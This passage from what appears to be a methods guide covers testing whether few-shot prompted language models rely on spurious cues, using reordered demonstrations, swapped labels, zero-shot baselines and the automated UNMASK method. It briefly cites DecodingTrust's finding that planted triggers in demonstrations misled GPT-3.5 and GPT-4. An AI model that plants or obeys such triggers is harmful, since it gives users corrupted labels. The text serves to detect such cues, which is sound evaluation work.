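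When reordering the demonstrations, the user should compare the label of each input across orders, not just the total accuracy. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) proposes a similar measure, inter-prompt reliability, which is the agreement between a model's labels under differently worded prompts with the same meaning. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the user also needs to repeat one prompt unchanged to measure how much disagreement is due to chance. Reordering may also hint at a planted trigger, since *DecodingTrust* reports that triggers misled GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more when the demonstrations containing them were close to the new input.

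A prompt without examples is a useful baseline because examples do not always help. Dennstädt, Fauser and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing a Resource-Light and Low-Code Large Language Model System for Information Extraction*, used five open models to extract facts from 61 German mammography reports. All five did worse with one or three examples. The best model's accuracy fell from 72.9% with no examples to 67.5% with one and 57.1% with three. Rewriting the prompts to state each question clearly raised its accuracy to 85.3%.

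Such a fall in score doesn't prove that a model followed a cue. Dennstädt and colleagues suggest that the long examples, each a whole report, overloaded the models. Answers in the wrong form can also lower the score. In *Benchmarking large language models for pathogen–disease classification in post-acute infection syndromes*, 10.8% of Qwen2.5-72B's answers were invalid when the prompt had three examples. Users should count invalid answers separately.

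The whole test is practical for a short task. With 400 inputs, running the original prompt, one with swapped labels, five with the demonstrations in other orders and one without demonstrations requires 3,200 answers. The list of cues is the weakest part of the test, because none of these runs can show that the list is complete.

### Finding cues automatically

Ravuru and Srivastava designed UNMASK to suggest cues without human help. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. UNMASK keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in two different parts of the data. It then has GPT-4o rewrite texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and measures whether the trained classifier becomes less likely to choose the label associated with that pattern.

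The rewriting step is needed because models don't rely on every correlation in their training data. On MultiNLI, UNMASK selected ten patterns, including word overlap and negation. BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a related model, relied on six. One pattern raised the odds of its label about tenfold, yet neither model relied on it. The rewriting was fairly dependable, as 94 of the 100 checked texts kept their correct label.

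Ravuru and Srivastava tested UNMASK only on classifiers trained on labelled data, so its performance on few-shot prompts is uncertain. The rewriting step should still work, since it requires only the model's label probabilities, or repeated answers if those are unavailable. But the results would apply only to the set of demonstrations tested, so the user would have to repeat the test after changing them.

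The statistical filter is less suitable for a prompt. It discards patterns that match a label by chance, but a chance match among 16 demonstrations can still mislead a model given only those 16. Testing every proposed pattern that fits the labels in the demonstrations would be safer. The filter is more useful for checking a large collection from which a user plans to draw demonstrations.

UNMASK also can't directly find cues that are hard to express as a short program, such as topic, style or meaning, though it can sometimes detect them through particular words. On the toxic comments, its patterns covered six of the eight identities without using the identity labels, but missed "male" and "female". In the film and restaurant prompt, it could find the topic cue only through words such as "film" or "waiter".
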